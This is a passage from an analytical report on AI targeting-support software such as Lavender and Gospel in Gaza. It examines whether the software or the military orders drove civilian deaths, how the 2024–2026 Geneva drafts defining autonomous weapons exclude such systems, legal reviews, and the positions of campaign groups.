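The software's clearest effect was on the number of targets nominated. Israel had run out of targets in earlier wars, but an officer called C. told +972 Magazine that with Lavender "the targets never end". Fang argues that this reverses cause and effect, because the army first decided to kill junior members and then adopted software to find them. The timing partly supports her, since the new rules came on 7 October and the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks later.

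But the tool existed before the order. The head of data science at Unit 8200 said in his 2023 lecture that it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads during the 2021 war. Yossi Sariel's 2021 book recommended such a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. An order to kill tens of thousands of unidentified men would have meant little without a way to identify them, and the commanders who gave it presumably knew they had one.

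Once an army has more names than bombs, adding names to the list no longer adds deaths. E., another officer, said the army stopped the mass bombing of junior militants mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. When there are plenty of names, refusing a strike may spare one household but lead to the bombing of another. C. said that when an attack was called off, "you immediately move on to the next target", with another 36,000 waiting.

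The share attacked also depends on whether officers refuse, and under time pressure they seldom do. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that tools which recommend targets, unlike those that only process intelligence, may let people offload the decision about who dies. Baker blames speed. In US Army exercises with Maven, the goal by 2024 was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or 72 seconds per decision for each of 20 soldiers. He contrasts this with Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On shifts that British officers led, staff reconsidered the risks before approving a strike, and there were no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage.

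Delay may have caught mistakes, as Baker concludes, but the British officers also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so Fyfe's comparison can't separate the effect of pace from that of orders any better than the Gaza death toll can. Baker also attributes the failure to look up the school in Minab to a rate of 1,000 decisions an hour, but that rate was a goal in an exercise. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, or roughly 42 an hour.

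Strikes kill more people when they are timed for when the target's family is home. An officer called A. told +972 Magazine that a typical calculation was one Hamas member plus ten other people in the house, usually women and children. The preference for striking people at home was a policy, but the army could hardly have carried it out against thousands of people at once without software that alerted officers when each of them came home. Software can also raise deaths per strike when the orders stay the same. According to Firstpost, the army estimated the risk to civilians with a crude statistical model. If a model predicts five people in a house that holds fifteen, an officer following a limit of five kills fifteen.

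Orders can change all three numbers too. A broader definition of a Hamas member adds names to the list. A higher limit makes strikes deadlier and allows more of them. B. said that when the limit was five, officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home.

### The records that could separate the two explanations

| Record | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Each nomination, with its origin (software or analyst), score and outcome | How many strikes began with software, and how often officers refused | Totals for Gospel (12,000 targets) and Lavender (37,000 names), but no count of refusals |
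| Dated orders on limits, homes and munitions | Whether deaths per strike followed the orders | Insiders' accounts, and the army's admission that the rules changed |
| Expected and actual deaths for each strike | Whether software underestimated how many people were inside | Outside counts of the dead for many strikes, but not the army's estimates |
| Results of the older, slower method | What the army could have done without the software | Target totals from earlier wars |

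With the first three records, an analyst could compare strikes just before and just after the limit fell from 15 to five, a change unrelated to Lavender. The analyst could also compare strikes before and after the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists unchecked. The two changes came about a week apart, so monthly totals would not separate their effects.

Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian casualties, has the closest thing to public data on deaths per strike. Its *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* quotes the New York Times as saying that the group documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times its count for any comparable period anywhere in the world. The figure is consistent with a looser limit, but an army that strikes more often will also carry out more strikes this deadly, even if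 its average strike kills no more people. The count also doesn't show how the army found each target.

### What a rule on the software alone would change

The evidence on deaths per strike favours those who blame the orders, because the limit on such deaths rose on the first day of the war and the army admits that it changed its rules. Those who blame the software have the better case on the number of junior members attacked, because nobody has explained how officers could have identified and located tens of thousands of men by hand within weeks. Neither side can say what share of the killing its explanation accounts for.

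A treaty that banned only software like Lavender would probably have shortened the list. It would not have affected the power targets, the limit of 20 or the unguided bombs, and officers could have applied the same rules to everyone they found by hand. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more.

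Rules about orders alone also have gaps. The law already forbids excessive civilian harm but sets no number, and Israel says it complied. In the invented example above, banning the software or restoring the old limit would each cut deaths from 50,000 to 5,000, and only doing both would return them to 500. Some rules could restrict both the software and the orders. For example, states could forbid home-tracking alerts for junior targets, or forbid armies to apply a single casualty limit to everyone on a list that software produced.

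## How definitions of autonomous weapons leave these systems out

States would have to define targeting software before they could restrict it. So far their diplomats have worked on defining autonomous weapons, and each definition depends on what a weapon does at the moment of attack. These definitions leave out Lavender and Gospel, which recommend targets before an attack begins.

Two systems from earlier sections illustrate the boundary of these definitions. Officers reportedly used Lavender on junior targets with a 20-second review of each, and a pilot dropped the bomb. The Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance follows an object that its pilot has picked.

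### The American and Red Cross definitions

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in Eurasia Review's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, covers a weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

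Lavender fails this test for three reasons. It is not a weapon system, because it cannot damage anything. It does not engage targets, because an aircraft does that. A pilot intervenes after the software has finished, and would do so even if the officer's review added nothing. Sari (2026), a legal paper on target selection by autonomous weapons, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. That definition fits the pilot better than the intelligence officer. An army could therefore abolish the 20-second review, send Lavender's names straight to its pilots, and still not be using an autonomous weapon as the directive defines one.

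The Ukrainian drone attacks alone, but only after the pilot has selected the target. The Pentagon's directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still use terminal guidance to home in on a target, and it may point out potential targets to the operator. A Hornet drone that flies to an area and finds a lorry there by itself would count as autonomous.

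The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts more weight on what the user knows. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty, quotes the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon. In that description, the weapon triggers a strike itself, in response to sensor information and on the basis of a "generalized 'target profile'", so the user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)" or exactly when and where the force will land.

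Part of the ICRC's description fits Lavender. Its weighted traits and threshold form a generalised target profile, with phone records in place of sensor readings. But the profile only puts a name on a list, and a person then orders the strike. The officer also knows whom he is approving. Whether he has chosen the man is harder to say, and that question came up in another form in Geneva in 2026. The Ukrainian pilot both knows and chooses the target, so that drone is outside the ICRC's description too.

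### The clause on nominal human input

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the Geneva expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Governments that wanted a treaty could therefore work on the same text as those that did not. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, led the group through a series of drafts known as the rolling text.

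The draft of 26 July 2024 described an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does, but extended the description to weapon systems that "require only nominal human input after activation". The next sentence excluded mines, remote-controlled munitions, unexploded ordnance and "autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Article 36 welcomed the clause on nominal input as a guard against loopholes and agreed that systems that are not weapons are out of scope.

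The clause would have prevented one way of evading the rules. Suppose a loitering munition finds lorries by itself and shows each one to an operator, who presses "attack" within two seconds every time. The weapon is not autonomous under the Pentagon's wording because the operator has intervened, but it is under the July 2024 draft because the operator's input is nominal.

Lavender would still have fallen outside the definition, because the clause applied only to weapon systems and the next sentence excluded everything else. It could be included only by treating Lavender, the tracking program and the aircraft as a single weapon system, with the officer's 20 seconds as the nominal input. But then the pilot's release of the bomb would also have to count as nominal, and the exclusion for systems that are not weapons would have very little effect.

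By December 2025 the clause was gone. The chair had issued several drafts in between, from November 2024 to September 2025, according to *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks. The deletion probably happened before the December draft, because Acheson (2026) does not include it among the chair's main changes to that draft in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, though that list is incomplete. Neither Acheson nor Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, on the September 2025 session, names a state that asked for the deletion or gives a reason for it.

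The clause may have been removed because of its wording. It explained nominal input as operation without "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", and the American delegation said in September 2026 that it had objected to the phrase "context appropriate" in the past. The United States may therefore have opposed the clause, but this is not evidence that it asked for the removal. The chair may also have wanted a definition that engineers could apply without judging how attentive an operator was.

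Before the deletion, in the July 2024 text, a lack of human judgement could bring a weapon into the definition. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, human judgement is required only for weapons that the definition already covers. If an operator presses "attack" for every lorry, the weapon is outside the definition, so the requirement for judgement does not apply to it.

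### The disputes over "identify" and "functionally integrated"

The September 2025 draft described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention. Several delegations wanted to restore a third verb from earlier drafts, "identify". Varella reports that these delegations turned out to mean different things by it.

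Some took "identify" to mean developing a target profile, for example working out which features distinguish a rocket lorry from other lorries. Others took it to mean recognising an object that matches a profile somebody has already supplied. The difference matters because a weapon has to perform every listed function to count as autonomous. The ICRC warned that on the first reading a weapon would have to set its own target profile, which many autonomous weapons cannot do. A loitering munition loaded with the image of a particular type of radar would then fall outside the definition, although nobody chooses which radar it hits.

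Lavender would pass the harder test because the program itself worked out which traits distinguish known militants. On the first reading of "identify", it does more of the identifying than most of the weapons the treaty would cover, but the treaty would still exclude it because it cannot engage a target.

The December draft restored "identify" and added a sentence saying that a system is not excluded just because a human operator sets the parameters of the target. That sentence rules out the first reading. Some observers told the chair that it was not enough, according to Acheson.

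The other disputed phrase concerned what counts as one system. The September draft referred to an "integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". In December the chair changed "integrated" to "functionally integrated". Either wording could cover targeting software that the term "weapon system" alone would not. If a database, a tracking program and a drone work as one unit, the combination can be the autonomous weapon even when no single part is.

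On 31 August 2026 the chair proposed replacing an older phrase with the plainer "operate together", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the meetings. Israel and South Africa both welcomed the change, but for nearly opposite reasons. Israel said it eased concerns about the "potentially broad scope" of the old phrase, while South Africa said it reflected situations in which a weapon works as part of a broader set of systems. Israel's wish to limit how much technology counts as part of a weapon is understandable, since Gospel and Lavender pass targets to weapons that other units operate.

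Delegates also disagreed over whether the definition should require that the components "can" identify, select and engage targets, or that they operate together "to" do so. Israel and Greece preferred "to", which links the components to the functions more tightly. Britain, Germany, Norway, Canada, Belgium and South Africa wanted "can", which would cover a drone able to perform these functions by itself even when an operator is steering it.

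States also had an older dispute over whether the definition should include the word "lethal". In 2025, supporters of the word included Israel, Ukraine, the United States, Russia and China. Opponents replied that the law of armed conflict does not classify weapons by whether they kill. A proposal in the last week to add "with lethal force" reopened the dispute, and Norway, Canada, Denmark and Belgium said they preferred "force" alone or no addition. The word makes no difference to whether the definition covers Lavender, whose purpose is to find people to kill, but it could exclude weapons meant to injure people or disable machines.

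### The consensus report of September 2026

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised report but asked delegations not to comment on paragraph 25, the definition, because it might still change, according to the United Nations. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the number of countries as 128. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report under the symbol CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The transcripts of that week are not official records and contain obvious errors, so the wording of paragraph 25 has to come from the report itself.

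The transcripts are good enough to show how the paragraph is built. A few hours before adoption, in den Bosch read out the understandings on which the group had worked. With the drafts that delegations debated that week, they give this outline:

- The main clause covers combinations of weapons and other components that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention.
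- The first sentence of subparagraph (a) keeps a system in when people have only set the kind of target it may attack.
- The second sentence takes a system out when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target, or a specific group of targets.
- Subparagraph (b) keeps a system in even if it is used in a way that kills nobody.
- Subparagraph (c) leaves the definition open to later changes.

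According to the United Nations, the chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. The definition does not depend on what a system was designed for, and the group had declined proposals to define systems by their purpose or main function. This closes one loophole, because a manufacturer cannot exclude a drone by calling its hunting mode a secondary feature.

He also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. A category within which the system decides which objects to attack does not qualify. For example, "the third tank company, now in that wood" is a specific group, but "tanks in this district" is a category, so a drone sent to look for them still falls within the definition.

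The table applies each definition to the two test cases and to a drone that searches an area by itself.

| Definition | Lavender as reported | Drone with terminal guidance | Drone that searches an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Out. It is not a weapon, and people select and attack | Out. The pilot selects the target | In |
| ICRC description | Out. The officer knows the target and people trigger the strike | Out. The pilot knows and chooses the target | In |
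| Geneva draft, July 2024 | Out. It is not a weapon system | Out. The pilot's choice is more than nominal input | In, even if an operator confirms every target without thinking |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Out. People intervene in selecting and engaging | Out. The pilot selects the target | In, unless an operator confirms each target |
| Paragraph 25, as the chair explained it | Out. People intervene before the attack | Out, because the pilot determines the target | In, unless personnel have determined the specific target |

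The fourth column changes most from draft to draft. Lavender and the Ukrainian drone are both excluded in every row, though the reason for excluding the drone changes. A drone that could both finish a pilot's approach and find targets in an area by itself would always meet the main clause of paragraph 25, so a given flight would fall outside the definition only if the pilot chose the target.

### Whether approving a target means determining it

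Suppose targeting software proposes a lorry, an officer approves it after four seconds, and the army launches a drone that can find and attack lorries by itself. The drone is "capable of" everything in the definition's main clause, so whether the rules on autonomous weapons cover the attack depends on whether the officer has "determined the specific target".

A person who approves a strike on a lorry flagged by an AI system has determined the target, in the ordinary meaning of the word. To determine something is to settle it, and the lorry would not have been struck if the person had refused. The rule does not mention how the person learned of the lorry. If a scout had reported it by radio, nobody would say that the scout had determined the target. In the debate of 1 September, Israel similarly said that the essential question was who determines the target. Its delegate said that once the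 personnel have done so, the human has already made the "critical targeting judgment".

The case against depends on the chair's word "themselves", which separates people's own determinations from those of the system. He used it of groups of targets, but it would be odd to require more of personnel who pick a convoy than of those who pick a single lorry. If software searched 10,000 lorries and put one forward, and the officer had neither the time nor the evidence to disagree, then the software chose the lorry and his approval was little more than a formality.

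The first reading is likely to prevail. It is closer to the text, it doesn't require finding out what the officer was thinking, and states that use targeting software will prefer it. The clause on nominal human input would have supported the other reading, because it required readers to consider the quality of the human contribution. Without that clause, an approval given in seconds can keep software like Lavender outside the definition, and can also exclude a weapon that would otherwise meet it.

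Norway's delegate read the exclusion more strictly, as covering one highly individual target, such as a vehicle with a particular number plate, or one group with a clear common identity, such as a convoy on a certain road. Under this reading, a weapon loaded with the names of three combatants in different parts of the battlefield still meets the definition. An army therefore could not put 37,000 names into a fleet of drones and claim that people had determined every target, but it could approve each name separately and launch one drone per name.

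Brazil tried to narrow the exclusion further by requiring personnel to determine the circumstances of the attack as well as the target. Otherwise, it argued, a weapon would escape the definition even if its operators had no idea how the attack would unfold. For example, an officer might approve a man as a target, and a drone with home-tracking software might wait to attack until his phone enters his house. The officer would have chosen the target, but the software would determine when the drone struck, regardless of who else was inside. Brazil's wording would keep that drone inside the definition.

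Israel opposed the draft version of this idea, which required people to determine "the moment of engagement". China objected that operators of victim-activated weapons, which have existed since the First World War, cannot know the moment in advance, and that the change would cover many weapons that are not autonomous. Britain proposed "circumstances of engagement" instead, and the United States "timing of attack". Singapore thought that nobody can determine circumstances, which include the weather and the enemy's behaviour, and suggested requiring personnel only to take the anticipated circumstances into account. Brazil replied that this would defeat the purpose. The chair did not mention timing or circumstances in the understandings he read out on 4 September.

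The text's requirement for human judgement may not help much either, even where it applies, because it is so loosely written that an officer's quick approval of a machine's proposal could satisfy it. Turkey welcomed draft language that lets people exercise control indirectly, because it gave "useful flexibility for systems relying on decision support". The United States said control and human judgement have no status as customary law. It welcomed the chair's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement", because the group had never agreed on the term "human control". In its view, automated measures in weapons have carried out human judgements for decades.

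### Two more years of talks

In September the expert group recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse its text and decide how to continue. Governments disagreed about what should follow. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is also a machine transcript, Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but wanted negotiations to start from the agreed text. Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restrictions.

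The conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of the 21st. It gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate the month before.

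The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference chose a weaker verb, which some reports give as "elaborate" and others as "develop".

The mandate gives the experts time to reopen the definition, and subparagraph (c) allows them to. But they decide by consensus, so any state that uses targeting software can block its inclusion. When delegations debated paragraph 25 on 1 September, they argued about timing, lethal force and how the components must work together, and none proposed covering software that only nominates targets.

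### The case for a narrow definition, and the case against

A treaty on autonomous weapons that included all targeting software would presumably cover Delta and the app that sends a scout's coordinates to the nearest gun, and perhaps any spreadsheet that ranks targets by importance. Governments that rely on such tools every day would refuse to sign, or would sign only a text too weak to restrict anything. Strict rules suit a small class of weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and states are more likely to accept it if it does not also forbid an analyst to use software to look for a sniper.

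Narrow rules are probably easier to enforce too. An investigator who recovers a drone can look for a camera, a guidance module and a program that recognises lorries. Lavender is harder to inspect because it runs on a server in a military headquarters, and whether officers use it properly depends on how long they look at a screen. The advantage is smaller than it seems, since a software update may be enough to let a drone find targets on its own.

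Blanchard and Bruun's comparison for SIPRI gives some support for treating decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons, because errors in decision support harm civilians only when a person acts on them. Rules on where a drone may fly and for how long would make little sense for a database. But a definition limited to the attack phase leaves out the case Blanchard and Bruun warn about, in which operators passively approve whatever the software recommends.

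The narrow definition covers only weapons that attack without human approval. The main argument against it is that an army can avoid the limits by adding an approval step, whether or not the person approving is paying attention. An officer who presses a button every five seconds can approve 5,760 targets in an eight-hour shift. By assigning one officer per shift, an army could exempt a fleet of drones from limits on target types, area and duration. An army that removed the button, but spent weeks testing its drones and confined them to a few square kilometres of empty front, would have to obey every limit, even though it might well kill fewer civilians.

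The narrow definition also applies some safeguards where they are least useful. The December 2025 draft calls on states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" in connection with autonomous weapons. But automation bias matters most when a person is supposed to check each recommendation, which is how armies say they use decision support. The draft also calls for interfaces that people can understand. This would not apply to an officer reading a Lavender score.

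France gave the best reply to worries about a wide definition when it said that including a weapon does not ban it. The prohibitions are in another part of the text, so the definition can be broad while the bans stay narrow. The same reasoning applies to weapons whose targets a person confirms with a token click, and restoring the clause on nominal human input would be a modest way to cover them. Governments would need a test for "nominal", such as whether operators reject planted mistakes in exercises, but they already have to judge vaguer things, such as whether civilian harm is excessive.

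The draft does not work as well for software that is not part of a weapon, because most of it concerns activating, limiting and switching off a machine that attacks. The ICRC wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people. It also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships, and not civilian objects that become targets through their use, such as a house where a militant sleeps. Applied to Lavender's nominations, the two rules would have ruled out scoring people and bombing their homes, but the second would also have ruled out much ordinary targeting of buildings that fighters occupy. Few armies would agree to such limits in a rule about software, so separate rules for nomination are more realistic than a longer definition.

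### Legal reviews of software

States may already have a duty to check some of this software, even without a new definition. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software counts as any of these.

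The argument against legal review of targeting support software is that the software is not a means of warfare, a term that usually covers weapons and the equipment used to deliver them. Armies have never sent maps, binoculars or radios for legal review, though all of them influence who gets hit, and on this view software that informs a decision is in the same category. A review would also have little to examine, because the lawfulness of using a ranked list of targets depends on what an officer does with it. Lawyers would approve almost any such program because someone could use it lawfully.

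The reply is that these programs, unlike binoculars, propose targets. A program that ranks people for attack is part of the attack, and its error rate affects distinction as directly as a bomb's accuracy does. The word "method" also covers the way an army fights as well as its hardware. Automatically adopting a list of names and then bombing the houses of the people on it is a way of fighting, even if the list is only a database. This argument is stronger for Lavender and Gospel than for Delta in its basic use, where soldiers enter the targets themselves. It suggests drawing the line where software starts to nominate targets.

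The Geneva drafts recommend legal reviews only for autonomous weapons, so they do not settle the matter. The December 2025 draft says that states "should" carry out these reviews, and Acheson reports that some observers complained that this turns an existing duty into advice. Turkey, which has not joined the protocol, stated that it would review weapons only in accordance with its own obligations. Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol either, though American policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

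Under one provision in the draft, a change that significantly affects how a system identifies and selects targets would call for a new review. This would be useful if armies applied it to targeting software. Lowering Lavender's threshold overnight would be such a change. But a review limited to the program could miss changes to the checks around it. The army reportedly halved the human intelligence needed to back up a Lavender prediction, and it could have done so without changing the program. The reduction would have required a new review only if lawyers had reviewed the software and the procedure for approving its output as one method of warfare.

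## How campaigners against killer robots treat AI targeting support

In *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza*, a statement on +972 Magazine's reporting, Stop Killer Robots agrees with the diplomats that Lavender is "not an autonomous weapon", because a person separately decides whether to strike each target it recommends. The campaign still argues that Lavender "demonstrates key issues with autonomous weapons", namely digital dehumanisation and the loss of meaningful human control. It calls for prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapons. Those rules would not apply to Lavender, so it is unclear how the example supports the demand.

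### Digital dehumanisation and human control

The campaign uses "digital dehumanisation" to describe machines sorting people as sets of data points and armies or police acting on the result. It applies the term to the ranking of Gaza's general population as potential targets based on behavioural profiles. For example, if a man replaces a phone buried in the rubble of his house, the profile records only that he changed phones, and his score can rise without anybody learning why.

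Part of the complaint is about mistakes. The campaign cites the reported 10 per cent error rate and the legal rule that attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. But campaigners intend the term to cover more than mistakes. Even if Lavender had been right about all 37,000 people, it would still have screened almost every resident of Gaza as a possible target, which the campaign considers a violation of human dignity. The law of armed conflict does not go that far. It lets an army kill a fighter in his sleep, whether a computer or a person put him on the target list.

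One objection is that armies reduced people to records long before they had computers. Intelligence services kept card indexes of suspects, and an artillery crew firing at map coordinates has less information about the people there than Lavender uses. Campaigners can answer that a card index covered suspects while Lavender reportedly covered nearly everyone, and that somebody had to read about a man before writing his card. This answer makes their argument depend partly on human attention. Having an officer spend two hours on a man's file would weaken the complaint about killing him but not the complaint about scoring the whole population.

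The concept of digital dehumanisation also doesn't cover most of the people killed in a typical strike on a home. The software marked one man in the house. Commanders reduced the rest of his family to a number without needing a machine, when they reportedly allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant.

The complaint about loss of meaningful human control concerns how the army used the program. The campaign quotes the report that officers had "sweeping approval" to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. According to the Washington Post's sources, the army originally required two pieces of human intelligence for each name. If it had kept that requirement, people would have had far more control over the same program. An army can restore human control by changing its orders, but to stop ranking a population it would have to give up software like Lavender.

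### Testing the step from Lavender to the treaty

The treaty would not have protected the people Lavender marked, but the case is evidence of how armies behave. If the officers' accounts are right, people who were free to reject Lavender's targets approved them in about 20 seconds each. An army that checks so little when its procedure requires a check is unlikely to take more care with a weapon that needs no approval.

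The same evidence counts against part of the campaign's proposed treaty, which would let armies keep some autonomous weapons as long as people supervise them and can switch them off. In Gaza people did supervise the output, but by the officers' account, within weeks they were barely checking it. A soldier watching twenty drones could end up doing the same. The campaign's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people doesn't depend on attentive supervisors, so the evidence from Lavender supports that ban much better than it supports rules on supervision.

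Campaigners could also hope that a treaty would change what people find acceptable. If states agreed that a drone may not attack a man because his data fit a profile, officers would find it harder to defend bombing his house for the same reason. The landmine treaty is a partial precedent, since some governments that never joined it still cut back their use of antipersonnel mines. But several European members began to withdraw from that treaty in 2025. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the opposite effect, because armies could cite its exemption for targets that people have chosen as proof that a person's approval makes an attack acceptable.

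### How the campaign's position moved

The campaign has since begun to address targeting software directly. In its annual report for 2025, Stop Killer Robots explained its wider mandate with the phrase "the pipeline of harm". The report describes a process that begins when somebody gathers people's data without their informed agreement. The data then serve as a means of controlling people and as input to software that may single out individuals as targets, with autonomous weapons "merely the endpoint". Lavender fits this description except that the endpoint was a piloted aircraft. The campaign's new mission statement still puts the treaty first, but adds support for "legal and other norms" that ensure meaningful human control, counter digital dehumanisation and reduce automated harm.

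At an intergovernmental summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called for laws instead of guidelines. Elizabeth Minor, its head of policy, rejected every weapon and military tool that turns a person into "a data point for killing". That description covers Lavender and probably Ukraine's Avengers system when it marks a soldier on an operator's screen. She cited both Gaza and Ukraine as proof of the danger, although software in the two wars proposes very different targets in very different places.

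The war with Iran began at the end of that month. In its first week Peter Asaro, a media scholar and the campaign's vice chair, told the news agency AFP that the United States and Israel had probably used AI to identify targets, Malay Mail (2026) reported. He inferred this from the number of targets and what seemed a very short planning phase. The inference was weak, because staff can prepare targets long before an air campaign, but American officials have since confirmed that Maven helped to identify targets. Rather than asking about autonomy, Asaro asked to what degree people were checking each listed target and its legality.

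By June 2026 the campaign was calling on states to stop using any AI system, including generative AI, as the basis for targeting decisions until rules are in place, and to disclose immediately what role AI plays in their use of force. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, joined the call in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). At a UN meeting that June, the Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026) linked decision-support systems to massive civilian casualties in Gaza and argued that automation bias and time pressure undermine accountable decisions even where a person nominally oversees them.

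The campaign also signed a joint statement with Access Now, European Digital Rights and many other groups, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*. The signatories of Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) want companies to stop supplying AI for the "military kill chain" (the targeting cycle) and states to stop using AI tools in targeting. They also want states to stop exporting software that supports military decisions, even for non-lethal purposes, until meaningful human control and accountability are possible. They do not accept a "human in the loop" as a remedy at present, because they expect human review at the speed of AI targeting to become a rubber stamp.

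Stop Killer Robots wrote *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) in August to brief governments before the last Geneva session on the treaty text. The briefing mentions reports that link military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza, then turns to autonomous weapons. Its three recommendations are all about the treaty, and it does not mention the moratorium. The omission makes sense in a paper for diplomats about to debate that treaty, but a diplomat who read only this briefing would not learn that the campaign wants states to stop using AI to choose targets.

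### Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross

Human Rights Watch concluded that the four Israeli tools it examined in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which raises the risk to civilians and creates conditions in which Israeli forces may violate the law. It did not trace any particular unlawful strike to the software, and it relies on +972 Magazine for its account of the 20-second reviews.

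Human Rights Watch's June 2026 briefing makes a broader legal argument in three parts, the first of which concerns testing. The law requires attackers to anticipate the effects of the means they use, so an army that cannot foresee how its software will perform breaks the law by using it to attack people, even if no civilian dies. Human Rights Watch says armies have tested their software on the battlefield instead of beforehand. The reported check on Lavender is an example, since the army was already at war when staff took their sample.

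Human Rights Watch also argues that an army cannot use time pressure it created itself to excuse poor checking. Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, and a unit under fire has less time than a headquarters. But if commanders choose a method that produces targets faster than staff can verify them, they have caused the shortage of time themselves. This argument applies to the reported strikes on junior militants at home, where the army could often have waited.

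An officer judging a target may be unable to see why the software proposed that name because its method is too hard to interpret, because nobody disclosed the data, because the program is classified, or because the unit has no procedure for asking. Engineers can make the software's method easier to understand, but they cannot give the officer more time or declassify the data.

The moratorium is less carefully worded than the argument for it. Human Rights Watch does not say what makes an AI system "the basis" of a targeting decision. If it means the only reason for a strike, an army could avoid the moratorium by adding a second reason. If it means any contribution, the moratorium would stop a Ukrainian operator from attacking a tank that software had marked on his screen, even though he can see that it is a tank. Human Rights Watch also says that different uses of military AI call for different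 responses, which is hard to reconcile with a single moratorium for all targeting. States could lift it only when all systems were explainable, predictable and reliable. Much image-recognition software may never be explainable, so the moratorium might never end.

The International Committee of the Red Cross is not a member of the campaign and takes a milder position. It generally holds that decision-support software should help people make the judgements the law requires, not replace those judgements. In March 2024 it published a report on AI in military decisions to use force with the Geneva Academy, a research centre on the law of armed conflict. But its calls for new binding rules in 2026 concerned autonomous weapons. In August it renewed a joint appeal with the United Nations for bans and restrictions on them, according to Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines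 autonomously target* (2026). In November it urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, Anews reported. Under its position on decision support, an army could keep a program like Lavender if people really judged each name.

### Article 36's rules for AI-based targeting

The British group Article 36 proposes separate rules for software that nominates targets. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Richard Moyes with Albane Guyot, calls on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. Those rules would have three main requirements, and Gaza is a good test case for each.

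The first is that AI systems must not be the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. By the officers' account, the army would have broken this rule whenever it attacked a junior target based on a score and a male voice. The army says analysts independently examined every target, so the software only started the inquiry. The Washington Post's sources described cases in between. An attack based on a score and two pieces of human intelligence would probably comply, but whether one piece is enough is arguable. The rule would not affect the bombing of a tower block that officers had found by themselves.

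An inspector would struggle to verify compliance, because the written file can mislead. If an officer attached an intercepted call to every name, the file would show two grounds for each strike, the call and Lavender's score. But if Lavender had already used that call to calculate the score, there would really be only one. A better test would compare how often reviewers reject nominations with how often the software is wrong. If spot checks found 100 mistakes in 1,000 nominations and reviewers had rejected two, the software would have been the primary basis for the strikes, whatever the files contained. But an inspector would need the army's own records to make that comparison.

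Article 36 also wants states to recognise that people have a right to reject the use of their personal data in military targeting systems. A resident of Gaza could hardly have exercised this right against Unit 8200, because objecting would have identified him, the army might have treated his refusal as suspicious, and no army will delete a suspected militant's phone records because he objects. The right makes more sense against companies, and Article 36 wants states to require them to protect it. A messaging company would then have to refuse to hand over lists of a chat group's members. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that nobody should reuse data beyond the legitimate purpose it was collected for.

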